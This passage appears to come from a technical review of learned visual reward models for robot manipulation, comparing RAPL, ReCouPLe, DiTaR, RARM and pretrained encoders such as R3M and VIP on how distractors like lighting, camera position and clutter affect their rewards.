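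Larger networks did not reliably help. In Reacher, with the most data, performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. Tien and colleagues also used Gleave and colleagues' measure of distance between reward functions to compare the rewards learned by a smaller and a larger network with the true reward. The larger network's reward was closer to the true one on the training attempts (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that robots visited while optimising the learned rewards (0.707 against 0.598).

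Letting the user correct the robot as it learns may not be enough to fix this. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, ranked them against each other and the older attempts, and trained further. After 50 rounds, the policies were still poor even though accuracy remained high.

Missing information also led to reliance on false cues. When the reward network for the Feeding task received no data about the food, it put more weight on the spoon's position and on irrelevant joint movements. Policies trained on its reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and they succeeded only 4.0 percent of the time. With the food data, they succeeded 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.3 percent in the main experiment, so results for this task vary widely between set-ups. An encoder that discards a relevant detail would cause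 the same problem, because a reward trained on rankings could then fit them only with features that happen to accompany that detail.

### The direct reward model in the RAPL study

Tian and colleagues found a similar failure with images. They started their direct preference reward model from the same ImageNet network as RAPL and, as with RAPL, trained only the last layer, using the same rankings. It did nearly as well as RAPL in X-Magical, but a simulated Franka arm trained with it almost never learned the grouping task. This fits the model's attention maps, which were brightest on the arm and the background.

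To find out whether the learning algorithm was to blame, Tian and colleagues plotted the model's reward alongside the robot's true success. After 350 rounds of training, the reward was high but true success was still near zero. As in Reacher, the algorithm was successfully optimising a bad reward.

Doubling the rankings to 300 shifted the bright areas slightly towards the objects, though the arm still stood out. Tian and colleagues describe the improvement in success as slight, but they also report that RAPL, with half the rankings, outperformed this model by 75 percent. If that figure is a ratio, the model reached about 40 percent success, which would be a substantial gain. On the real robot, too, the direct model improved clearly with 60 rankings instead of 20. More rankings can help, perhaps because a larger random sample includes more cases where following a false cue gives the wrong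 ranking.

The evidence that this model relied on distractors is suggestive but indirect. Its average Spearman correlation with the true reward fell from 0.38 on the grouping task to 0.26 on the clutter task, whereas RAPL's rose from 0.59 to 0.61. But the clutter task was also mechanically harder. When a Kuka arm replaced the Franka, the direct model's correlation fell to 0.31, while RAPL's fell further, to 0.47. If the direct model had depended heavily on the arm's appearance, its correlation should have fallen more. It may have relied on the arm's position, which is related to progress but doesn't indicate whether the objects moved together.

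### Adding the reason to the ranking

If rankings fail because they leave out the reason for each preference, the person ranking the videos can supply it. In ReCouPLe, a method by Hwang and colleagues, some or all of the rankings come with a short explanation, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the explanation into a vector u and the task description into a vector t. A trainable encoder turns each video into a vector v, and the reward is the inner product v · t.

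ReCouPLe splits v into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

v = v₁ + v₂, where v₁ = (v · u / ‖u‖²) u

The reward splits in the same way, into v₁ · t and v₂ · t. For example, if u = (1, 0), t = (1, 1), and v is (3, 4) for the preferred video and (1, 0) for the other, the full rewards are 7 and 1. The parts along the reason are 3 and 1, and the remainders are 4 and 0.

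Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the parts along the reason, so these have to account for the person's choice. The stricter version of ReCouPLe also penalises the squared difference between the remainders, here (4 − 0)² = 16. If the remainders differ because of colour, the penalty pushes the encoder to stop using colour to tell the videos apart. A looser version requires only that the parts along the reason differ more than the remainders do. Both versions limit how much of the total reward may come from the reason, so that the remainder does not vanish.

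Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation with a red cube and a blue cube of different sizes. The robot always had to handle the larger cube, whose colour was fixed for each task during training. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward was higher for the better of two videos. The table gives these percentages for models with camera images as input. The last two columns come from models trained on all four tasks together, and the ReCouPLe figures are for the stricter version.

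| Task (larger cube in training) | One task, rankings only: same colours | One task, rankings only: swapped | Four tasks, rankings only: swapped | Four tasks, ReCouPLe: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up (red) | 83.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 96.0 |
| Push (blue) | 100 | 61.0 | 86.7 | 100 |
| Place (blue) | 98.0 | 46.0 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Pull (red) | 100 | 5.3 | 58.7 | 98.0 |

The pulling task shows causal confusion most clearly. The reward was right every time with the original colours and wrong about 19 times out of 20 after the swap. Training on four tasks together helped even without reasons, probably because red went with the better videos in two tasks and blue in the other two. A simpler method that received the same reasons but did not split the embedding scored 80.7 to 96.7 percent, so part of ReCouPLe's gain comes from how it uses the reasons.

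Hwang and colleagues also tested the background as a distractor. In one Meta-World task, the better attempts took place on a blue floor and the worse ones on a grey floor, and a second task reversed the colors. The worse attempts were also visibly clumsier, with ten times as much random variation added to the movements. Yet after the floors were swapped, rewards trained on rankings alone were right only 23.3 and 11.3 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 and 90.0 percent for the looser version of ReCouPLe.

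In a version of the cube test that used object positions, sizes and colours as input instead of images, adding rankings did not make up for a lack of reasons. With two tasks and 2,000 rankings for each, rankings alone reached 69.3 percent on the swapped picking task, while ReCouPLe reached 73.3 percent with 200. Training on 1,000 rankings, a quarter of them with reasons, gave 78.3 percent.

Because the researchers controlled colour and background, these experiments show that rankings can teach a reward to follow either one, but not how often this would happen in practice. Within each task, the false cue matched the preferred videos perfectly, a stronger correlation than in most real datasets, and programs supplied the rankings and reasons. The image encoder was an ordinary convolutional network that learned from the rankings, not a preference-tuned version of R3M, VIP or LIV.

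Other kinds of feedback can supply the missing information without words. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses training on selected ties to address a similar problem in language models, where learned rewards often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful. In the box example, a tie would be two equally good videos that differ only in the colour of the box. If the loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible orders, it is 1.20 when a red box adds 2.2 points to the reward and 0.69 when colour has no effect, so training lowers the weight on colour.

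A person can also rearrange the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person moves objects while the robot's motion stays fixed. In one test, a laptop and a cup were near each other, but only the laptop was relevant. No model learned this from corrections to the robot's motion, but one model learned something close to the true feature after edits that moved the laptop away.

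### Does comparison with liked videos prevent this?

Tian and colleagues can respond to much of this evidence by arguing that RAPL uses rankings only to learn which features matter and gets the rest of the reward by comparing behavior with preferred videos.

This limits some errors. The mismatch between two embeddings is never negative, so the optimal-transport reward cannot rise above zero, and a robot that reproduces a liked video already gets close to zero. The reward therefore can't keep increasing with speed. If the embedding records speed, an arm that spins much faster than in the liked videos loses reward, and so does one that carries the spoon behind the person's head. The failures in Reacher and Feeding would therefore be much less likely.

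Rankings can, however, teach the reward to depend on a distractor that correlates with the preferred videos. In the shadow calculation at the start of this section, the shadow's weight rose under RAPL's own loss. If the preferred videos also have little shadow, the reward will penalise a good attempt on a day when the shadow moves. Training only the last layer offers no special protection, since the direct model was trained the same way and still failed.

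The choice of videos makes RAPL's results harder to interpret. In the simulations, Tian and colleagues selected the videos for ranking so that their true rewards were spread roughly evenly, to reduce bias. The rankings therefore cover poor, middling and excellent attempts, whereas videos from a half-trained robot might consist mostly of failures. Selecting videos this way also requires knowing the true reward, which is unavailable when the goal is to learn a real person's preferences.

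Even when rewards are evenly spread, distractors may still vary with them. Red blocks, for example, could be more common in high-reward videos than in low-reward ones, and Tian and colleagues do not report whether any colour was. The selection can't explain RAPL's lead over the direct model, because both learned from the same videos, but it may have made RAPL's task easier than an ordinary collection would have. The real-robot study is somewhat reassuring because 20 rankings of the policy's own attempts were enough, but it did not pair the better attempts with a particular colour, background or light.

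The RAPL results are good evidence that comparison with preferred videos makes a reward harder to exploit when there are few rankings. They do not show that RAPL would ignore a distractor that was correlated with the better videos. Testing that would require training RAPL on rankings with such a correlation and then reversing the correlation, as Hwang and colleagues did with their cubes.

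## Do the rewards move when only the scene changes?

A reward could come to depend on a shadow or the colour of a floor for the reasons above, but finding out how strongly a particular reward depends on them requires measurement.

### One attempt, two scenes

In the ideal test, a researcher records one attempt at a task and makes a second version of the video in which only a distractor differs. This is easy in a simulator, which can replay the recorded positions of the robot and objects and render them under different lighting. With a real robot, software can tint the frames, or a second camera can film the same attempt. The reward function then scores both versions frame by frame, and any difference in reward comes from the change in scene.

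*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applies the same logic to vision-language models that score robot videos. It keeps the frames fixed and changes only the wording of the instruction, so differences in score reflect the wording. These models can also give different answers to the same question, and the paper checks for this on 300 video-instruction pairs. A frozen encoder normally gives the same embedding for the same image, so a test of its reward would hardly need this check.

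It is natural to compare the difference with how much the score changes over the whole attempt in the original scene. In the earlier lamp example, the lamp added 2 to the distance at the start and 4 at the end, which is about as much as the change of 3 over the whole task.

The test should also include a failed attempt, because the most important requirement is that success still scores higher than failure in the altered scene. A goal-image reward is worth testing twice, once with the original goal photograph and once with a photograph from the altered scene. The second run would show how much of the problem a new photograph solves.

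### The missing test for TCN, R3M, VIP and LIV

No published test seems to measure how rewards from R3M, VIP or LIV change when only the scene changes, and the original TCN paper does not report such a test either. The closest experiments on each method either change something besides the scene or do not measure the reward.

Nair and colleagues evaluated R3M only as a frozen input to policies. The original *VIP* paper (2022) compared the encoder's reward with the simulator's from three camera positions, but the planner ran separately for each camera, so the behaviour could differ as well as the view. For LIV, Ma and colleagues showed that the distance to the goal still carries information about progress in robot videos with unfamiliar viewpoints and robot bodies, but they used different videos rather than two versions of the same attempt.

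Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Beyond Pixels*. They write that reward models trained on large robot datasets, a group in which they include LIV, overfit to appearance and give wrong scores to scenes that have the same meaning but look different. They present this as background to their own method, not as a result of testing LIV.

Bhateja, Guo and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence about VIP in *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training*. They started from different video encoders and trained networks on robot data to predict future reward. In videos with distractor objects, the predictions of the network that started from VIP became jagged and no longer rose steadily. But this network had been trained further, and its predictions are not VIP's own distance reward. The videos with and without distractors also showed different attempts.

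*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of VIP that changes the behaviour instead of the scene. It scored one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt, giving a point whenever a model's estimate of progress reached a new high. VIP gave the failed attempt 82 percent as many points as the successful one. If that gap is typical, a scene change would not have to be large to hide the difference between success and failure, but a single pair of videos can't show whether the gap is typical.

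### Camera and lighting changes in newer rewards

Direct measurements do exist for newer video rewards. Li and colleagues altered the camera or the lighting in videos of expert attempts, left the robot's behaviour unchanged, and compared four reward models:

- ReWiND predicts how far along a task is from video and a written instruction. Its training includes videos partly played in reverse, to teach it what losing progress looks like.
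- VIPER gives a high reward to frames that a video-prediction model considers probable.
- Diffusion Reward depends on how uncertain a video-generating model is about what follows the recent frames.
- DiTaR, their own method, tries to separate the task from everything else before computing a reward.

The table shows the percentage change in reward, first on simulated Meta-World videos and then on real ones. The camera and lighting rows give the size of the change, so smaller is better. The last row is a control in which the researchers cut the video into chunks and shuffled them, which should lower a reward that follows the task.

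| Change to the video | ReWiND | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | DiTaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position shifted | 59.5 / 60.8 | 44.6 / 10.2 | 42.8 / 32.3 | 24.3 / 4.2 |
| Camera turned by 8 degrees | 55.0 / 30.0 | 40.9 / 16.1 | 44.7 / 34.7 | 28.3 / 4.3 |
| Heavy lighting change | 30.1 / 10.2 | 49.7 / 29.5 | 39.3 / 21.0 | 19.4 / 1.6 |
| Chunks shuffled | −15.9 / +19.1 | −9.3 / −11.8 | +0.5 / −1.6 | −28.9 / −7.0 |

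All four rewards changed when only the camera or the lighting changed. ReWiND is the most similar to the encoders in this debate because it also learns progress from the order of frames. Shifting the camera changed its reward by about 60 percent in both settings. However, it has trained layers on top of its image features, so its figures can't be used as estimates for VIP or R3M.

DiTaR's rewards changed least in every camera and lighting test. Its training has two stages. In the first, a network reconstructs the later part of a five-frame clip from the earlier part, the written instruction and a small code. The instruction already describes the task, so the code should mostly hold other visual details. The second stage freezes this network, withholds the instruction from the part that reconstructs the frames, and trains a second code to supply the missing information. Only this second code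 goes to the reward model.

Another network predicts the second code from the recent frames and the instruction. If e is its average squared error, the score is exp(−e), and the reward is the current score minus the score four steps earlier. For example, if the error falls from 0.7 to 0.4 over those four steps, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and the reward is 0.17.

DiTaR is evidence that a reward can become less sensitive to lighting and viewpoint without people ranking videos, although people still contribute written instructions.

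The comparison does not separate the effect of DiTaR's two-stage method from that of its more varied training data, which could account for part of its lead. About 95 percent of DiTaR's training data came from three large collections of real robot videos, with different robots and camera positions, while the other models learned from expert videos of the simulated test tasks. When Li and colleagues replaced the two-stage encoder with a simpler one that had no access to language, the success rate of the resulting policies on Meta-World fell from 94.3 to 67.2 percent. But they did not report how much the simpler version's reward changed with the camera or the light.

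DiTaR is also quite sensitive to scene changes. On Meta-World, turning the camera by 8 degrees changed its reward about as much as shuffling the video (28.3 against 28.9 percent). On real videos, shuffling had the larger effect (7.0 against 4.3 percent). For VIPER on Meta-World, shifting the camera had almost five times the effect of shuffling. These comparisons are rough because the shuffling figures are signed averages, in which increases and decreases can cancel out.

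Shuffling would also be a poor control for the four older encoders. A goal-image score is computed separately for each frame, so shuffling the frames doesn't change its average over a video. A failed attempt would be a better control.

The appendix to the DiTaR paper extends the visual tests only to more viewpoints. On ManiSkill, another set of simulated tasks, turning the camera by 4 to 32 degrees produced a relative change in ReWiND's reward that was 3.8 to 10.7 times DiTaR's. Switching to a second camera changed ReWiND's reward by 18.5 percent and DiTaR's by 3.2 percent. None of the reward tests adds an object or changes the background, so the results don't show how either would affect the rewards.

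### What a percentage can hide

A 59.5 percent change in reward may do no harm. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) train a reward model only to put states in the right order, on the grounds that the absolute scale of a reward is generally not meaningful. If every attempt lasts N steps, multiplying every reward by a positive number a and adding a constant b changes a total reward of G to aG + bN, so the same policy still has the highest total.

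Suppose the embedding distance to the goal is 10, 9, 8 and 7 at four moments of a successful attempt, and the reward is the fall in distance from one moment to the next. The table shows three ways a distractor might change these numbers. The last column is the Spearman correlation between closeness to the goal and true progress.

| Scene | Distances | Change in mean distance | Rewards | Spearman correlation |
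|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 9, 8, 7 | – | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Constant offset | 15, 14, 13, 12 | 59% | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Weaker signal | 10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.4 | 14% | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 |
| Flicker | 10, 8, 9, 7 | 0% | 2, −1, 2 | 0.8 |

The constant offset produces the largest percentage but doesn't change any reward. With the flicker, the robot loses a point for a step of real progress, even though the mean stays the same. The fixed lamp in the earlier example weakened the signal, but a moving distractor can have the same effect as the flicker.

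In one of Li and colleagues' examples, zooming in by a quarter on a video of a robot pressing a button changed ReWiND's average reward by 42.2 percent. The reward still rose over the attempt, but at a lower level, so the change looks more like an offset than a fluctuation. A robot might learn nearly as well from the lower rewards.

Percentage changes also depend on where a reward's zero lies. If the average reward is 1 and a lamp shifts it by 0.6, the change is 60 percent. Adding 100 to every reward would cut the change to 0.6 percent without helping the robot. Under the same zoom, VIPER's average reward changed by 314.1 percent and DiTaR's by 1.4 percent. The two rewards measure different things on different scales, so the ratio of these percentages is hard to interpret.

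However, a constant added to the reward is harmless only if the robot can't affect how long an attempt lasts. If the attempt ends on success and the lamp adds 1 to the reward at every step, a robot that finishes at step 50 out of 250 misses 200 units of added reward, so it may learn to delay finishing.

Keeping states in the right order isn't always enough either. Suppose one route passes through two states worth 2 each, and another passes through states worth 1 and 4. The second route has the higher total, 5 to 4. If a distractor lowers the 4 to 2.5, the states keep their order, but the first route now has the higher total, 4 to 3.5.

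Krack and colleagues reduce the risk by using the learned score only as a supplement to a signal for success. If R is that signal and φ the learned score, the robot receives

R + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. A theorem from 1999 guarantees that the added terms leave the best policy unchanged, so errors in φ can slow learning but can't make the wrong behaviour optimal. The guarantee requires φ to depend on the full state, and Krack and colleagues point out that it no longer strictly holds when a camera sees only part of it. A goal-image reward used alone doesn't have this protection, because there is no separate success signal for the theorem to preserve.

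### Four edits to one folded shirt

RARM, Yang and colleagues' reward model, compares the robot's last few frames with clips from one successful demonstration. It measures the robot's progress by the best-matching clip's position in the demonstration. The robot receives a reward of 1 when its progress reaches a new high and the match is strong enough, and 0 otherwise.

The comparison network learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. Its training pulls together clips from the same part of a video and pushes them away from clips from other parts, clips from other videos and clips played backwards. Yang and colleagues crop and recolour each clip independently, so two clips that should match may differ in framing and colour. TCN's second camera serves a similar purpose, while R3M's training has no equivalent.

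To test robustness, the researchers took one successful attempt at folding a shirt and edited the video in four ways:

- white spots and halos that imitate glare
- a green tint
- a black box covering part of the image
- a perspective warp that imitates a tilted camera

They then estimated progress again, using a different, unedited demonstration as the reference. In all four cases, the estimate stayed close to a straight line from start to finish.

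This is almost the ideal test, but it uses only one attempt. Yang and colleagues give no error figures and did not apply the edits to any other reward model. The tint and the warp also resemble the recolouring and cropping used in training. RARM's progress estimate cannot fall, by definition, so an upward curve is partly built in. A harder test would be to edit a failed attempt and check whether glare or a tint made it look successful.

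In another experiment, they changed the demonstration instead of the robot's video. On a simulated pulling task, policies learned about as well when the object in the demonstration differed from the robot's in colour, shape and texture. They tested two objects, with two runs each. The result is encouraging for tasks where the object's appearance is a distractor.

The real-robot experiments included changing light and background clutter. After 90 practice attempts, the robot successfully folded a shirt in 25 of 30 trials with RARM's reward, compared with 9 of 30 with Robometer's. There were no matching runs in an unchanging scene, so these results do not show how much the light or clutter mattered. Yang and colleagues expect that large changes in viewpoint or scene could make RARM less reliable.

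### Policies in altered scenes

There is far more evidence on how scene changes affect policies than on how they affect rewards. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 encoders, including R3M, VIP and MVP. For each encoder, the researchers trained 60 small policies on frozen embeddings, one for each combination of ten simulated tasks, two cameras and three random seeds. Each policy learned from 10 demonstrations. They then ran 9,000 evaluations in scenes with changed lighting, changed textures, or one, three or nine added household objects.

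In the original scenes, R3M and VIP comfortably beat standard image encoders. In the altered scenes, the best encoder designed for robots ranked only seventh. DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, outperformed R3M, VIP and MVP under every kind of change except added objects in Meta-World. The Meta-World result for added objects is an average over different numbers of objects, and it favours encoders that start from a high success rate. As the number of objects grew, several transformers trained without labels lost less of their performance than R3M and VIP did.

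Among the transformers, the best predictor of success in altered scenes was how well the network's attention picked out objects. A transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention shows how much weight each patch receives. Burns and colleagues turned these weights into an outline and measured its overlap with the true object using the Jaccard index, which divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs and a tendency to recognise objects by shape instead of texture were both poor predictors of robustness.

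The finding also held in a small test on a real robot. When the lighting direction and the screwdriver's position changed, a policy using MoCo-v3, which has a high Jaccard index, picked up the screwdriver in 4 of 10 attempts, while the policy using MVP never did. But the researchers could not apply this predictor to R3M or VIP, which are convolutional networks without such attention maps.

Differences in image augmentation may explain part of the gap. DINO and MoCo-v3 learned to match versions of an image that differed in colour, blur and other ways, while R3M and VIP used only random crops and MVP used no augmentation. Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of augmentations matters more than whether training uses labels.

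Learning from video may not in itself make an encoder fragile. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) trained a network to match nearby video frames after cropping, blurring and recolouring them. On a test of recognising objects in video, it scored 70.6 percent on the clearest frames and 57.2 percent when nearby, harder frames were also counted. A network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 67.7 and 52.4 percent. Several earlier video methods did much worse, so the training method matters. But the test measures object recognition, and a reward needs the different skill of telling early frames from late ones.

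Policies trained only in the original scene also performed much worse in the lighting and clutter tests of *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*. The paper's own encoder, CAIP, learned to match images with the hand movements that followed. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three tasks.

| Encoder | Original scene | Two added objects | Extra bulb | Dimmed light |
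|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP | 52.1 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5 image encoder | 36.1 | 28.5 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| CAIP | 81.3 | 52.8 | 51.4 | 43.1 |

CAIP had the highest success rate in every scene, but when objects were added, it kept 65 percent of its original performance while the Qwen encoder kept 79 percent. R3M was not tested in the altered scenes. In the unchanged scene, it averaged 17.4 percent over six tasks, the lowest of nine encoders.

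*When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that policies built on pretrained encoders fail after minor changes to a scene. Adding a module that learns which parts of the image matter for the task made the policies more robust, so the encoders' features still contained the useful information. A goal-image reward has no such module to select that information.

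### From a failing policy to a changing reward

If a new lamp makes a policy fail, the embeddings from its frozen encoder must have changed, because the same embeddings would have led the policy to the same actions. This reasoning applies to added objects only if they don't physically get in the robot's way. The results of Burns and colleagues are therefore good evidence that R3M and VIP embeddings change with irrelevant parts of the scene.

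A robust policy does not prove that the reward is robust, because the two can respond differently to the same change in the embedding. A policy may give no weight to a number in the embedding that a lamp changes by 4, while the distance to the goal counts that change in full. A policy can also amplify a small change. If one of its layers multiplies a number in the embedding by 50, a lamp that changes this number by 0.1 changes the layer's output by 5 but the distance to the goal by at most 0.1.

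A reward can also be corrected in a way that a policy cannot. Suppose new lighting adds the same vector v to every embedding. With a goal photograph taken in the new light, the distance is

‖(f(o) + v) − (f(g) + v)‖ = ‖f(o) − f(g)‖

and the reward is exactly what it was before. A policy trained under the old light still receives the unfamiliar input f(o) + v and may fail. Real lighting is unlikely to shift every image by the same vector, so a new photograph would probably remove only part of the error. Scoring the same attempt with both photographs would measure how much is left for R3M, VIP or LIV.

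## Does the gain come from the human rankings?

Nobody has measured directly how R3M's reward changes with the scene, so the case for tuning encoders on rankings depends heavily on the comparisons in the RAPL papers. RAPL's reward led to about 70 percent success on the grouping task, and R3M's to little more than 10 percent at best. But the two encoders differed in more than the use of rankings. RAPL's was also trained on images of the robot's own table, showing both good and bad attempts, and it started from different weights.

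### RAPL's correlations in full

Failing rewards are hard to tell apart when their success rates are all near zero, so Tian and colleagues also compared each reward with the simulated person's true reward. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two over each video and averaged it over 100 videos. Every reward in the table is an optimal-transport reward except the direct preference reward model.

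| Reward | Grouping | Clutter | Grouping with a Kuka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct preference reward model | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MVP, further trained on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet network | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Only RAPL and the direct model learned from rankings, and they have the two highest correlations on every task. Tian and colleagues give no correlations for TCC, and these would have shown how well training on in-domain video works without rankings.

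### Most of the gap was there before the cubes

The clutter task adds four cubes and irrelevant colours to the grouping task. If distractors were the main reason for RAPL's lead, its lead over every encoder that had not learned to ignore them should be larger on the clutter task.

| RAPL's lead over | Grouping | Clutter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 0.56 | 0.78 | +0.22 |
| MVP, further trained on task images | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
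| ImageNet network | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.05 |
| MVP | 0.69 | 0.53 | −0.16 |

From the plain table to the cluttered one, the gain grew over two of the encoders and shrank over the other two. The four encoders' average correlation barely changed, from 0.01 to 0.00. R3M's correlation fell by 0.20, which on its own would suggest a sizeable distractor effect, but MVP's rose by 0.18, and it is hard to believe that clutter helps MVP.

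Some of these changes may be due to chance. Tian and colleagues do not report how much the correlations varied between videos. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the standard error would be 0.05 for an average over 100 videos and about 0.07 for the difference between two such averages. R3M's fall and MVP's rise would be too large to dismiss easily, but the ImageNet network's change of 0.07 could easily be chance.

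R3M's correlation was also already close to zero, at 0.03, so a distractor that only added noise to its reward could lower it very little. A correlation falls clearly below zero only when the reward tends to rise as the true reward falls. The cubes may have had this effect on R3M's reward, but the clutter task also requires a different motion and has a slightly different true reward.

R3M already had 0.56 of its 0.78 deficit, or 72 percent, before the researchers added any distractors. This does not quite prove that distraction played no part on the plain table, because the arm takes up much of the image there and its appearance may have outweighed the small changes in the objects' positions.

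The Kuka test comes closer to changing only a distractor, because the task stays the same while the arm looks different. RAPL's correlation fell by 0.12, so the arm does affect its reward. Its lead over the ImageNet network roughly halved, from 0.68 to 0.35, although its lead over R3M grew slightly to 0.61. The two arms also move differently, so repainting the Franka would have better isolated the effect of appearance.

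### What RAPL had besides rankings

Further training on images of the robot's own task, without any rankings, raised MVP's correlation on the grouping task from −0.10 to 0.19, about two fifths of the way to RAPL's. The same training added only 0.03 on the clutter task and nothing with the Kuka arm. In-domain images therefore seem to explain part of the gap in the simplest case and very little elsewhere. MVP is a transformer and RAPL's network is not, so the proportion may not apply to R3M.

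Starting weights probably matter less. RAPL and the ImageNet network begin from the same ones, and RAPL still leads by 0.68. R3M has the same kind of 18-layer network with weights learned from video, and its reward was hardly better than the ImageNet network's. (The network in *VIP* has 50 layers, so these figures say nothing about how VIP would have done.)

RAPL's training loss also uses the same distance as its reward, whereas Nair and colleagues did not train R3M to make distances between whole videos meaningful. Hu and colleagues had already found R3M weak as an optimal-transport reward on tasks without distractors. Some of RAPL's advantage over R3M could come from this match between training and use, whatever the source of the training labels.

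The direct preference reward model helps separate the effect of the rankings from that of the matching. It learned from the same 150 rankings as RAPL, with the same network, but did not match videos. On the grouping task, the correlation was −0.09 for matching without rankings (the ImageNet network), 0.38 for rankings without matching, and 0.59 for both together. On the clutter task, the correlations were −0.02, 0.26 and 0.61. The rankings, along with anything else that came with them, therefore raised the correlation more than the matching did. But robots trained with the direct model almost never learned to group the objects, so a correlation of 0.38 was not enough in practice.

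RAPL was trained on both the human rankings and the task images, and the ImageNet network on neither, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings. To isolate it, one could attach the same new layer to R3M and train it on the same videos in three ways: with the true rankings, with randomly shuffled rankings, and with frame order alone. The difference between the results with true and shuffled rankings would show what the person's judgments contributed. Neither RAPL paper includes such a test or tunes R3M on rankings.

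The scoring also favours the ranked models. In the simulations, the same true reward produced the rankings and was used to judge the results. This is reasonable if the aim is to serve that person. But when the arm delivers one object and leaves the other behind, the true reward falls, while a reward that tracks only progress may rise. The correlation then drops because the progress reward ignores the person's preference, even though no distractor is involved. In X-Magical, TCC caught up with RAPL once the grouping preference was removed.

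### One model, six losses

Roy and colleagues ran the kind of control that the RAPL comparison lacks, but they compared time-based losses with each other, not with human rankings. They fine-tuned Google's SigLIP2, an image-and-text model, with each loss. The three held-out tasks were pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. The reward was the similarity between an image and a sentence describing the goal.

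They had the model pick the better moment in each of 10,000 pairs per task. They also measured the correlation between the reward and the order of the frames in 50 expert attempts per task.

| Training loss | Pairs in the right order (%) | Correlation with frame order |
|---|---|---|
| None (SigLIP2 as released) | 46.9 | −0.18 |
| TCN, adapted to text | 65.9 | 0.60 |
| R3M | 66.4 | 0.61 |
| VIP, text only | 58.1 | 0.32 |
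| VIP, text and images | 56.1 | 0.29 |
| LIV | 52.1 | 0.34 |
| Triplet | 68.9 | 0.63 |

Fine-tuning with R3M's loss improved accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, and replacing that loss with the triplet loss added another 2.5. The in-domain videos therefore mattered far more than the choice between these two losses. These correlations are not comparable with Tian and colleagues', because an expert's frame order is an easier target than a person's true reward. Still, they show that a loss like R3M's can produce a rising reward on unfamiliar tasks after modest training in the same simulator. The R3M encoder in the RAPL study had no such training.

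The choice of loss mattered more for VIP and LIV, whose accuracy was often close to chance. LIV's loss was also unstable, and Roy and colleagues had to lower its learning rate to get meaningful results, so LIV might have performed better with a different set-up.

The winning loss is simple. Let v be the embedding of the sentence, x an earlier frame, y a later frame and S the similarity. Then

L = max(0, S(v, x) − S(v, y) + α)

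where α is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.2, similarities of 0.5 for the earlier frame and 0.6 for the later one give a loss of 0.1. The loss reaches zero once the later frame leads by 0.2, and training then leaves that pair alone.

RAPL's loss makes much the same three-way comparison, with the best video in place of the sentence and the middle and worst videos in place of the later and earlier frames. Roy and colleagues call their best-performing loss ranking-based, but it ranks frames by time. Some of the apparent benefit of human rankings may therefore come from training on comparisons, which doesn't require human input. Replacing the human ranking in RAPL's loss with a time-based one would show how much of the benefit depends on human rankings.

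Roy and colleagues also scored the same moments from three cameras, which is a small test of the losses' distractor sensitivity. On the button task, with R3M's loss, the correlation was 0.82, 0.91 and 0.79, depending on the camera. With VIP's loss for text and images, it was −0.21, 0.57 and 0.64, so from one camera the reward tended to fall as the expert advanced, even though training had mixed the three views at random to discourage dependence on the camera. These results concern VIP's loss, not the released VIP encoder, but they suggest that encoders can differ a good deal in their sensitivity to the camera before anyone ranks a video.

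### Task information that is not a ranking

People can tell an encoder what matters in other ways. *Task-Induced Representation Learning* (Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues, 2022) compared encoders trained with and without information about the task, in scenes full of distractors. In one environment, a simulated walker moved in front of randomly chosen natural videos. The encoders learned from recordings of the walker standing, walking forwards and walking backwards. The researchers then froze the encoders and used their embeddings to train a policy for running.

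Some encoders learned without task information, by reconstructing images, predicting future images, or giving nearby frames similar representations and other frames different ones. Others learned to predict the rewards that would follow an image or to copy the recorded actions. A background video doesn't help predict rewards or copy actions, so training favors discarding it when the encoder has limited capacity.

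To check whether this happened, Yamada and colleagues trained small networks to identify which background video was playing from an embedding. The networks were perfectly accurate with the encoders that had no task information and much less accurate with the others. The encoders with task information also gave more accurate readings of the walker's joints. Across four environments, including a driving simulator and robot tasks with videos in the background, policies learned up to twice as fast with task information. The encoder that compared nearby frames did well in the shooting game Doom, which had fewer distractors, but much worse in the other three environments.

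Yamada and colleagues' study is stronger evidence about distractors than RAPL's clutter task, because they varied the background and measured what information the embedding kept. It supports Tian and colleagues' view that an encoder needs to learn what matters from something other than the video. But their encoder learned this from rewards and actions, without human rankings. DiTaR later used written instructions to reduce sensitivity to lighting and camera position. Yamada and colleagues, however, used the embeddings in policies, not in distance-based rewards.

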